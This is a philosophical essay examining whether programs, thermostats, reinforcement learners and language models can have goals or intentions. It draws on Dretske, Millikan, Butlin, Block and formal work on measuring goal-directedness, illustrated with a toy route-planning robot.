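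Dretske thinks learning is different. A caged rat gets food only if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates that the light is on, but at first this state doesn't make the rat press the lever. After the rat happens to press it at the right moment a few times, the state begins to cause pressing. This link would not have formed if the state had not coincided with the light, because pressing the lever when the state occurred would not have reliably brought food. So the state causes the pressing because of what it indicates, and nobody had to know that it indicated anything. Dretske says that the state thus acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple belief. He identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

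In a 1999 paper on machines, plants and animals, Dretske turns this into a condition on agency. An agent must think and act, and "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*). His example of something that fails the condition is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. Dretske objects that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. The rat, by contrast, would never have formed its habit if pressing the lever had brought no food.

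Dennett asked why the arrangement has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) considers the reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but finds it unsatisfying. It would not persuade Dennett, who attributes a minimal form of belief to thermostats. Butlin thinks a better reply might be that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. The planner has a little of this independence, because its map can come to show boxes its programmer didn't know about, while the thermostat program has none.

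Ludwig instead objects that beliefs don't have fixed effects. If Ava believes somebody has insulted her, she may hit him, plot against him or do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants. It is hard to see how learning that ties one state to one movement could account for this. Lockery and Stich similarly conclude that Dretske's account suits animal learning but is a poor model of human thought. The planner has some of the flexibility that the rat's link lacks, though the marks on its map didn't acquire their role through learning.

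### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan doesn't require learning. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she says roughly that a thing has a proper function if it exists because earlier things of its kind had a certain effect. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so even a heart too malformed to pump blood has that function.

Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, stresses that evolutionary history can define a function even for something new and unique to one animal. A flounder lying on a chessboard may take on a pattern that no flounder has shown before. But the mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of matching the fish to whatever is beneath it, so the pattern has the function of hiding this flounder on this chessboard.

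On Millikan's account, a tool can get its function from its maker's intention, and people can have intentions because selection shaped the mechanisms that produce them. A tool can have a function it cannot perform. Bauer gives the example of Samuel Langley's apparatus for launching his early flying machine, which was meant to give the machine lift, although the laws of physics made this impossible.

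By this standard, the greeting program has the function of printing its sentence, and perhaps of greeting people, much like the doormat. The planner's programmer designed the goal entry to make the search produce routes that end on the cell it names, so with D1 typed in, the entry has the function of getting the robot to D1. The map has the function of matching the room, and it is in error if it shows C1 as free when a box is there. This supplies one thing the planning view left out, a reason to say that the goal entry is about a corner of this room.

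Searle's supporters will call this borrowed meaning. Millikan can answer, much as Dennett did, that human intentions also get their functions from something else.

Bauer also describes the sceptic's view that selection sets no standards at all, and that surviving lineages have simply not died out. Talk of what hearts are supposed to do would then be a metaphor borrowed from the things people make. Oddly, the planner would then have a real function and the heart would not.

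### Two identical thermostats

Suppose two flats each run a copy of the thermostat program. In the first, a programmer typed in the thresholds 19 and 21. In the second, the thresholds started at 16 and 18, and a separate training program raised both by half a degree whenever an occupant pressed "warmer" and lowered both by half a degree whenever one pressed "cooler". Over the winter, the occupants pressed "warmer" six more times than "cooler", which brought the thresholds to 19 and 21. An engineer then removed the buttons and the training program. The two files are now byte-for-byte identical, and the same readings will produce the same heating.

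Dretske's account distinguishes the trained thermostat from the typed one. In the trained thermostat, a reading of 18.5 used to turn the heater off and now turns it on. The occupants' corrections caused this change, and they could settle on a stable pair of thresholds only because the readings vary with the room's temperature. If the sensor had been stuck at 20, the occupants would have kept switching the heater between always on and always off. So what the reading indicates helps to explain why it controls the heater, as in the rat. In the typed thermostat, the reading controls the heater in the same way because of what the programmer knew.

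The trained thermostat is a weak case, though, because a programmer wrote the line that links low readings to heating, and training only adjusted the numbers. One could also object that the occupants did the structuring by pressing the buttons when they felt cold. But people train dogs by rewarding the behavior they want, and few would conclude that a trained dog has only its owner's beliefs.

On Millikan's account, both thermostats can have functions, but the functions may differ. Suppose the programmer in the first flat had meant to type 18. If the heater then comes on at 18.5, that is a mistake, because she meant it to stay off at that temperature. The heater in the second flat also comes on at 18.5, but it does so correctly, as the occupants' corrections trained it to.

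| Account | Typed thermostat | Trained thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | a trace of belief | the same |
| Searle | borrowed meaning only | the same |
| Bratman | no plan, so no intention | the same |
| Dretske | a sensor that does its job because of what the programmer knew | at most a very simple belief |
| Millikan | a function from the programmer's intention | a function from the training |

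### Swampman

If somebody mixed up the two files, no test could show which one the occupants had trained. Critics of historical accounts think that whether something has a belief or a goal now can't depend on a difference that doesn't affect what it can do now.

Davidson's story of Swampman (1987) illustrates the same point with a person. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroying Davidson and, by pure coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica seems to recognise Davidson's friends and carry on his work. Davidson concluded that Swampman recognises nobody and means nothing by his words, because he has never met anyone or learned a word. But if Swampman walks to the tap and fills a glass, it is tempting to say that he wants a drink. In Ludwig's less exotic version, if you became convinced that you had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still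 explain what you were doing by giving your reasons.

Bauer reports that Millikan generally rejects such intuitions as a test of her theory. She is proposing a theoretical definition, as chemists did when they identified water with H2O, and people's inclination to call some other imaginary liquid "water" would not refute the chemists. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent immediately. Swampman could presumably become one fairly soon, since he would start learning as soon as he left the swamp. Millikan's reply is consistent, but it works better for content than for intention. Chemists had independent evidence about what water is made of, whereas much of our evidence about what intentions are comes from cases like the man at the tap.

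Defenders of the history requirement can also point to how much of Swampman's fit with his surroundings would be coincidence. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists some of the things that would have to match by luck, including eyes that suit the way light travels through the local air, lungs that suit its mixture of gases, and habits of speech that match the neighbours'. In an ordinary person, selection and learning explain this fit, just as the corrections explain why 19 and 21 suit the people in the second flat. But a critic can accept this and still say that history explains how people came to have beliefs without being part of what a belief is.

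The critics also doubt that content fixed by history could affect behaviour. The course notes *Robot Intentionality IV* illustrate the worry with a vending machine, which reacts to a coin's size and weight, not its value. If a brain state likewise has its effects through its chemistry, what it is about seems to make no difference. Dretske answers that what the state indicated during learning explains why its chemistry now leads to a particular movement. Ludwig replies that the state acquires its function only after it has gained control of the movement, so the function can't explain how it gained control. The earlier indicating explains that, but it took place before the state represented anything.

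Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, disputes an assumption behind the worry, that a state's causal powers must depend entirely on its local microscopic structure. The assumption is hard to give up for the thermostats, since the same bytes turn on the heater at the same readings in both flats. But history does seem to determine which outputs are mistakes, because no one could tell from the first flat's file alone that the programmer meant to type 18.

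### Goals from reinforcement learning

In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning, which nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn. He thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy for machines to meet.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In supervised learning, a training procedure gives the network a picture, compares its output with the correct label and adjusts its connection strengths to reduce the error. Patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas come to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore counts as an agent under Dretske's conditions, although it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin says it has a function,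 as a heart does, but no goal.

AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, each output affects the next input, and the feedback is a score that doesn't specify the right output. A good move may lead to a reward only several moves later, so the learner has to assign credit for later rewards to earlier moves.

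A method called Q-learning does this by storing an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect after each possible move in each cell, with later rewards counting for less. After every move, it adjusts the estimate for that move in the direction of this error:

```
R + γ × Q(next cell, best move there) − Q(this cell, this move)
```

R is the reward the learner has just received, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Suppose that reaching D1 earns 10 and ends the trip, and that other moves earn nothing. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the learner corrects each error in full. When the robot first moves from C1 to D1, the estimate for that move becomes 10. The next time it moves from B1 to C1, it earns nothing, but the estimate for that move becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. After a later move from A1 to B1, the estimate for that move becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot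 then goes east from A1 because doing so makes it possible to earn the 10 two moves later.

Butlin argues that such a learner has goals, because we can explain its outputs by how they contribute to reward over a whole trip. It still has them after training stops, since its moves still result from that process. Butlin would deny that a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the learner's moves had goals, because its training did not depend on what the moves led to. The route table is much like this copy, since a programmer made it by recording the planner's moves.

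The planner has no goals by this standard either. Butlin says that a robot with a hand-written program for getting through a maze makes moves that serve an end but hasn't learned to make them. The planner does learn where the boxes are, which is a small part of what R-Max, another reinforcement learner, does when it builds its own tables of where each move leads and what it earns. But no reward has ever changed how the planner chooses its moves. The trained thermostat misses the standard in a different way. The training program moved the thresholds in the direction each press indicated, and it kept no record of how heating the room affected later presses.

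The fact that engineers chose the reward is not a strong objection, since evolution likewise determined which foods a rat finds rewarding. A more serious limitation, which Butlin states himself, is that his account isn't meant to describe what a person has in mind when she acts for a goal, so a learner could have goals in his sense without intending anything.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further for learners that search ahead using a model of their surroundings, and argues that they may reasonably be said to act for reasons. A learner of this kind in the 25-cell room would search ahead as the planner does, but would also have a history of learning from rewards. That makes it a better candidate for intention than either the planner or the model-free learners in Ashton and Franklin's argument about legal intent.

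### Does training give a language model's states content?

The basic training of a language model resembles AlexNet's. The model predicts the next word of a text, and training adjusts its connections according to the word that actually comes next. The prediction doesn't affect how the text continues. Butlin therefore concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents, even though each word they write becomes part of their next input. He noted that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, using people's judgements of its replies. His conclusion doesn't automatically extend to models that learned through long tasks in which their earlier outputs affect what they face later.

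A state can have content even if the system it belongs to has no goals, as the "panda" pattern does on Dretske's account. The same could be true of the activity that Lindsey and colleagues identified with Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If training preserved the link from this activity to "Austin" because the activity correlates with Texas, then the activity has the function of indicating Texas.

An indicator correlates with many things at once, so it is hard to say which of them it represents. During training, the pattern correlated with texts that mention Texas at least as closely as with anything about the state itself. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues more generally that Dretske fails to get representation by combining correlation with function. There is at least some reason to say that the rat's brain state is about the lamp, because the food depended on whether the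 lamp was on. In basic training, the feedback depends on the next word, so a text that wrongly gave Houston as the capital of Texas would have pushed the model towards "Houston". This suggests that the pattern's function concerns what people write about Texas. Training that rewards a model for true answers, checked against the facts, would give a better reason to say that it concerns Texas itself.

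## Whether every program can be described as having a goal

Dennett, McCarthy and the behavioural tests for intention all let an observer ascribe a goal to a program if the program acts as something with that goal would act. Ascribing a goal this way would be uninformative if every possible behaviour were the best way to pursue some goal. Dennett rejected the idea that his lectern wants to stay put, because he had made up that wish after seeing that it stayed put. An observer can make up a goal like this for any deterministic program, and can choose the goal so that the program's behaviour serves it better than any other would.

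### A goal for every policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, try to make Dennett's idea mathematically exact. They describe a system that receives one of finitely many inputs and gives one of finitely many outputs at each step. They consider only its policy, which is the full rule for its behaviour and gives the probability of each output if the system uses chance.

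The observer then imagines an environment that reacts to the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At each step, the environment may also give a success signal, which the system never receives. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal for the imagined environment, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants success. The belief can be false, because the definition does not refer to the system's real surroundings.

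For the route planner, we could imagine an empty room where the robot succeeds by reaching D1 and its battery has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently before each move. Starting from A1, a three-move route succeeds with probability 0.99³, or about 0.970, and a five-move route with probability 0.951. The planner takes the three-move route, so its policy is optimal. Without the battery risk, a robot that wandered for a week before going to D1 would also be optimal, because only eventual success counts.

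Every policy is optimal for some environment. In what the companion paper calls the doom environment, the system never succeeds whatever it does, so all policies score zero and each is trivially optimal. A stricter condition is that there be an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy and for no others.

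Policies that use chance fail because they are mixtures of other policies. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to print "hello" or "goodbye". If "hello" succeeds with probability 0.8 and "goodbye" with probability 0.6, the program succeeds with probability 0.7, and always printing "hello" would be better. If the two words are equally likely to succeed, the program is optimal, but so are programs that always print the same word.

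The proof for deterministic policies gives a recipe that we can apply to the greeting program. Suppose somebody runs the program once a minute forever, and that it could have printed any line of up to 21 characters. In the imagined environment, each run gets a success signal with probability 3/4, but once a run has printed anything except "I intend to greet you", no later run can succeed. The greeting program goes *n* runs without success with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A program that first prints something else on its third run has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³, or 63/64. Any other departure also leaves some chance of never succeeding, so the greeting program's policy is the only optimal one.

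We can therefore say that the program wants a prize it can't see and believes it will lose the prize if it prints any other line. Nothing the program does contradicts this description, and the goal has nothing to do with greeting anybody. If a programmer changed the sentence to "I intend to rob you", we could use the same method to assign the program a new goal just as easily.

The recipe also works for the other three programs, and even for the buggy planner that missed the open route through row 5. If that planner's goal is to earn the prize for behaving exactly as it does, standing still was not a mistake. Every system is perfectly rational given such a goal, so the goal can't help anyone find a fault.

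The reply to Searle's wall example was that its labels covered only what had actually happened. That reply doesn't work here, because a policy also includes what the program would have done with every other input.

### What the theorem leaves out

Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new inputs, a condition similar to one of McCarthy's, does not exclude made-up goals. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, then what remains of the policy after any possible step is optimal for a suitably updated environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, but the agent must also assume, oddly, that it has not succeeded yet.

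To see why, suppose there is a 0.9 probability that an agent has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. There is a 0.1 probability that it hasn't, in which case it needs action B. The agent can't tell which situation it is in, but it should choose B because a second success is worth nothing to it. The greeting program's invented belief also meets the requirement. After each run, the environment still requires the same sentence, so the belief stays the same.

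The special status of deterministic policies depends on comparing each policy with all the others, including those that need more memory than the system has. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who has to turn off a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but can't remember whether she has passed any. If she always turns, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never turns, she misses the second. Among policies that need no memory, the only optimal one is to turn with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

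McGregor and colleagues say that the result is in a sense a "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They also say that their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. An observer can use the framework to find which ascriptions are consistent, but not which are better. They doubt that it will often, if ever, be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does, and they suspect that limits on memory and reasoning may be part of the reason. The framework also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

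So the theorem refutes the idea that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is optimal for one. It is a much weaker objection to Dennett's view, because the made-up goal, like the goal attributed to the lectern, never helps anyone predict anything new.

### Asking which description predicts better

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already proposed a way to compare descriptions. A device description specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system mostly does what is best for achieving it. Both can fit the same system, so the paper compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description.

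An observer usually has many descriptions of each kind to consider. Orseau and colleagues combine all the device descriptions into a weighted average, called a mixture, and do the same for the agent descriptions. If there were only two devices with equal weights, and they gave the observed moves probabilities of 0.20 and 0.04, the device mixture would give them 0.12. The observer starts with even odds between the two mixtures. Bayes' rule then says

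```
                     P(moves if agent)
P(agent) = -------------------------------------
           P(moves if agent) + P(moves if device)
```

where P(agent) is the probability that the system is an agent, given the moves it made.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, so a device is a table with 24 entries. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. Devices and agents can both make occasional errors.

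The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the moves. A lower number means a higher probability, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
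| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path straight to the magenta balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the agent mixture gave the moves about e^6.85, or 944, times the probability that the device mixture did. The odds started even, so they are now about 944 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours the agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

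The random path favours the device by about 12 to 1, but this only means that the device description fits better than the other one, because the method assumes that every path comes from one of the two. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and beat both mixtures.

The result for following walls also depends on which explanations the observer considers. Wanting a balloon was the only kind of goal in the agent mixture, so the score of 45.55 doesn't measure how well a wish to avoid walls would have done. Orseau and colleagues accept that one may be tempted to say the triangle has that wish, but they argue that this description loses its appeal once we have a simple rule, such as turning right whenever there is a wall ahead.

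In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A mixture of agents that each keep the same goal scored 92.14, against 64.49 for the devices, where lower is better. Allowing agents to change goals improved the agent score to 30.30. So whether the path was attributed to a device or an agent depended on whether the model allowed agents to change goals.

### The four programs compared by length

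If both descriptions predict a program perfectly, the comparison depends on their starting weights. One way to set these is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. This favors short descriptions over those produced by the recipe for trivial goals, which are longer because the invented environment has to contain the system's whole policy.

Ascribing a goal to the greeting program does not shorten its description. The program's sentence has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits each. A device description needs those bits plus an instruction to print them. An agent description needs the same bits to specify what the program wants to print, and must also include the fact that the program wants to print it. McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions led to the same conclusion.

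Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in placing thermostats on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The thermostat program is slightly better described as a device. From a wish to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, we can't predict that at 20 degrees the heater will stay on if it was on and off if it was off, unless we add a reluctance to switch. The code already specifies this behavior.

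While the room is empty, the route table can be described briefly either as taking the shortest route or as going along the row and then the column. But if there is a box on C1, the robot at B1 keeps pushing east, as the row-and-column rule predicts every time, while an agent that had noticed the box would go north. Suppose the observer allows the agent to choose wrongly one time in ten and divides that chance equally among the three wrong directions. Each push then has a probability of 1/30 and adds 3.4 to the agent's score, so ten pushes add 34.

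The planner seems to be the best case for describing a program as having a goal. Listing its first move for every position, goal and arrangement of boxes on the map would take about five billion entries, or about ten billion bits. The goal description "take a shortest open route to the goal, trying east, west, north, south in that order" takes 85 characters, or 680 bits. But the planner's own code is also a device description, since it describes how the planner responds to inputs, and it is much shorter than the list. With the search procedure written out in full, the code might take 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits.

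The same thing happens with every agent if the device mixture has a universal prior, meaning that it contains all possible programs, weighted by length. Some of these programs are interpreters, which can take any goal, work out the best actions and carry them out. An interpreter together with a goal is a device description, and it is longer than the agent description only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every goal. The agent description's advantage therefore can't exceed this fixed amount, however long the observer watches. In the grid world it could, because no table with 24 entries can plan a route.

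A fixed amount can still be large. If the code takes 8,000 bits and the goal takes 680, the 7,320-bit difference corresponds to odds of 2^7,320 to 1. But those odds depend on the language we use to measure length. In a programming language with a built-in command for finding shortest routes, the planner's code would shrink to its original ten lines or so and most of the difference would disappear, though the robot would behave as before.

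Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a device's computing time as well as its length. Planning takes time, and the agent description's planning time isn't counted, so this restores some of the agent description's advantage. The advantage may now be so large that everything might look like an agent, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows how much the answer depends on how we set up the comparison.

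For someone who has the planner's code, watching the robot can't produce any evidence for the agent description, because the code already predicts every move with certainty and no description can do better. Comparing the two descriptions also becomes rather artificial, because this device description itself includes a goal entry and a search for ways to reach it. The method remains useful to somebody who doesn't have the code or can't run it fast enough, because Orseau and colleagues define the probability relative to what an observer knows and can calculate. It was never meant to settle whether the goal entry in a known program is an intention.

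Their method can also favour a goal-based description of agents that contain no goal entry. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a neural network that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On Bratman's view, a network that only reacts to the board has no plan, and so has a weaker claim to intention than the planner. But describing the network in terms of goals may be more useful than describing the planner that way, because nobody has found a short mechanical description of the network.

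### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Later researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, not just whether it is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view. It scores a system by how much better an observer predicts the system's choices when assuming it has a goal than when treating every option as equally likely.

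In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer assumes that it wants cheese, but not that it is perfect at getting it. For each level of success, she uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that she assumes as little as possible about the mouse. Her best prediction is that the mouse has an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. This gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for pure guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (ln 2), and so does one that always goes away from it, because the cheese's position predicts the behaviour of both equally well.

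They then tested the measure on a grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score also fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they used the measure to search for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the enlarged area, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one they had given it.

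A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so the greeting program scores zero for goals about the weather. But suppose we give the program two options, printing its sentence or printing nothing, and measure its goal-directedness towards greeting visitors. If visitors are sometimes there to read the screen, always printing is the best policy, and the program scores 0.69 per run, as much as the perfect mouse. Over 40 runs it scores 27.7, while the planner can score at most 3 × ln 4, or 4.2, for its trip from A1 to D1, which consists of three choices among four directions. If we allow the greeting program only the option it really has, it scores zero.

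This is partly because longer tasks offer more evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. But the measure also compares the goal only with random choice. The explanation "It always prints this sentence" predicts the 40 runs perfectly and is simpler than a wish to greet people, but the measure doesn't consider it. The comparison between agents and devices is better on this point.

MacDermott and colleagues note that if we allow enough possible goals, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the trivial goal of taking the actions it takes. To avoid this, they recommend measuring goals that concern the state of the world, not the system's own outputs. This isn't always enough, because the greeting program's output, greeting a visitor, is also something that happens in the world. The score also depends on the situations in which we observe a system. The planner and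 the route table get the same score as long as the room is empty, and they can differ only if the test includes boxes.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random, and the other is to pick a reward at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best for earning it. A policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the second process. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small artificial worlds with ten states. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which policies from the second process did less often. By this standard, a robot whose job is to guard one cell would presumably look less goal-directed than one that travels about, because few randomly chosen rewards make it best to stay put.

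They also tried the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies with feedback on every token, the small pieces of text that the model predicts, and others with feedback on only one token in a sequence. They took the second kind to resemble training towards a distant goal. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copies apart from their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. The training therefore left a recognisable trace, but this is far from showing that the trace is a goal.

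Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, and that each shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Observing the mouse in one maze won't settle these questions. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so we can't distinguish seeking the black hole from wandering about.

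They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its raw connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that such networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings can do the same job. That may be true of these networks, but not of programs in general. Anyone can read the planner's goal entry, change D1 to A5 and watch the robot go elsewhere. The networks are also an odd choice for this test, since by Butlin's standard sorting points into groups gives them a function but not a goal.

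The argument about cheese is better. The planner's code settles some questions of this kind. From the code we can tell, for instance, that the robot will go to D1 whether or not the cat is there. We can't tell whether the goal is "be on D1" or "be on D1 by some route that the map shows as open", because no run of the planner would distinguish them. But we can't always settle exactly what a person wants either, and we don't conclude that she wants nothing. If a measure depends on which goals the observer chooses, we should state them, as we state the programming language when we measure a program's length.

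Newer work combines several kinds of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares agents' behaviour with the best possible policy, changes their surroundings, gives them several goals at once, and examines their internal states. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophy. One part of the test grades whether a system forms a stable goal and keeps to it when somebody tries to redirect it. The lowest grade is for systems that have no representation of a goal and behave purely reactively. The greeting program clearly belongs there. AlphaGo's move-picking network might too, although Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites a description in terms of what it wants.

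## Whether inner structure or determinism matters

In an empty room, nobody can tell the route planner from the route table by watching the robot. When there is a box on C1, the two programs behave differently, even if both have a map that shows it. The planner goes round the box, while the route table, which never reads a map, keeps pushing east.

But a programmer can cure this fault without adding a search. She runs the planner on every possible map and records its first move for every pair of position and goal. Each of the 25 cells can be free or blocked, so there are 2^25 maps, or about 34 million. With 600 entries for each map, the full table has about 20 billion entries at most. (The five billion cases counted earlier leave out maps that block the robot's own cell or the goal.) The program that uses the table is still short:

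```
while position is not goal and table[map, position, goal] is not "stop":
    next = neighbouring cell in direction table[map, position, goal]
    if next holds an obstacle:
        mark the obstacle on map
    else:
        move to next
```

If the robot meets an unexpected box on C1, the program marks the box, looks up B1 on the new map, and sends the robot north. It gets round every box the planner does, by the same route. At three bits per entry, the full table is about 7.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

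So going round a box doesn't show that a program plans. While the robot is still on B1, the planner's memory holds B2, C2, D2 and D1. The full table supplies only the next move, so it has no stored plan that could meet Bratman's conditions on intentions. This difference can affect behaviour if somebody edits the map during a run. The planner follows its stored route until it meets a box, whereas the full table uses the edited map at once. But if all new information comes from the robot's sensors, the two programs always make the same moves. Anyone who thinks only one of them could intend to reach D1 then has to appeal to how the programs work internally.

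### Block's machine of stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table to show that behaviour can't define intelligence. He restated the argument in *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995) as an objection to Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for, say, an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

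Block imagines programmers who list everything a judge could type in an hour. The list is finite because a keyboard has finitely many keys and typing speed is limited. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening message, and to keep the replies consistent they imagine what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." They then list everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each that fits the conversation so far, and continue until they have covered the full hour. The machine only has to find the judge's message and print the stored reply. It does as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block says it has the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every clever remark.

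The argument also applies to intention. If the judge asks about the weekend, the machine might print "I intend to visit my sister", and its later replies might mention the train and the present it is bringing. Yet nothing in the machine decides to visit anyone, since it is the same kind of program as the greeting program, with more entries.

Nobody could build such a machine. A keyboard with 30 keys allows about 10^147 different messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Block accepts this but says it doesn't matter when the question is how to define intelligence. If intelligence just meant passing the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be impossible even in a universe with different physical laws, just as a married bachelor would be.

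That answer works against a definition, but not against somebody who treats behaviour as evidence. Since nobody can build the machine, anything that keeps up an hour's sensible conversation must produce its replies some other way. How far we can infer structure from behaviour depends on the size of the task. In a room of 25 cells, an observer who sees only good detours can't rule out the full table. A room of 100 cells has 2^100 possible maps and 9,900 pairs of position and goal, so the full table would need about 10^34 entries. A robot that can cross any such room isn't reading its moves from a complete table, though it might still be following a simpler rule than the planner's search.

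Some critics think it chauvinistic to demand that an intelligent machine process information as people do. Block replies that he makes no such demand and claims only that looking up stored replies is unintelligent. He also notes that people might be able to continue a conversation forever if they had unlimited memory and motivation, whereas his machine would run out of entries. Similarly, the planner's search would work in a bigger room if a programmer gave it space for a bigger map, but the full table would need new entries. Block thinks a behaviourist can't use this difference, because describing it means separating the part that thinks from the parts that remember and provide motivation.

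Dennett responds to the machine by saying that an intelligent agent did the work in advance. He and Block therefore agree about where the clever remarks came from, but his response doesn't explain why we should credit the machine itself with an intention when its programmers only imagined what Aunt Bubbles would say.

### If the actions had different effects

A thing can also do by accident exactly what a goal requires. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a causal test, which roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would pass, since it would probably change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive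 to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this over repeated trials will choose left.

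The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. If she gives it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adapt to changes in the ice. So it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

This test rules out the made-up goals that an observer can assign to any deterministic program. An observer could say that the greeting program wants an invisible prize for printing its sentence, but the program would still print "I intend to greet you" if the prize went to "Good morning" instead. The route table fails the test when a box blocks the route. Kenton and colleagues explain why a thermostat fails too. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat program turns the device on at 18 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The falling readings are evidence of what has gone wrong, but no line of the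 code uses them as evidence.

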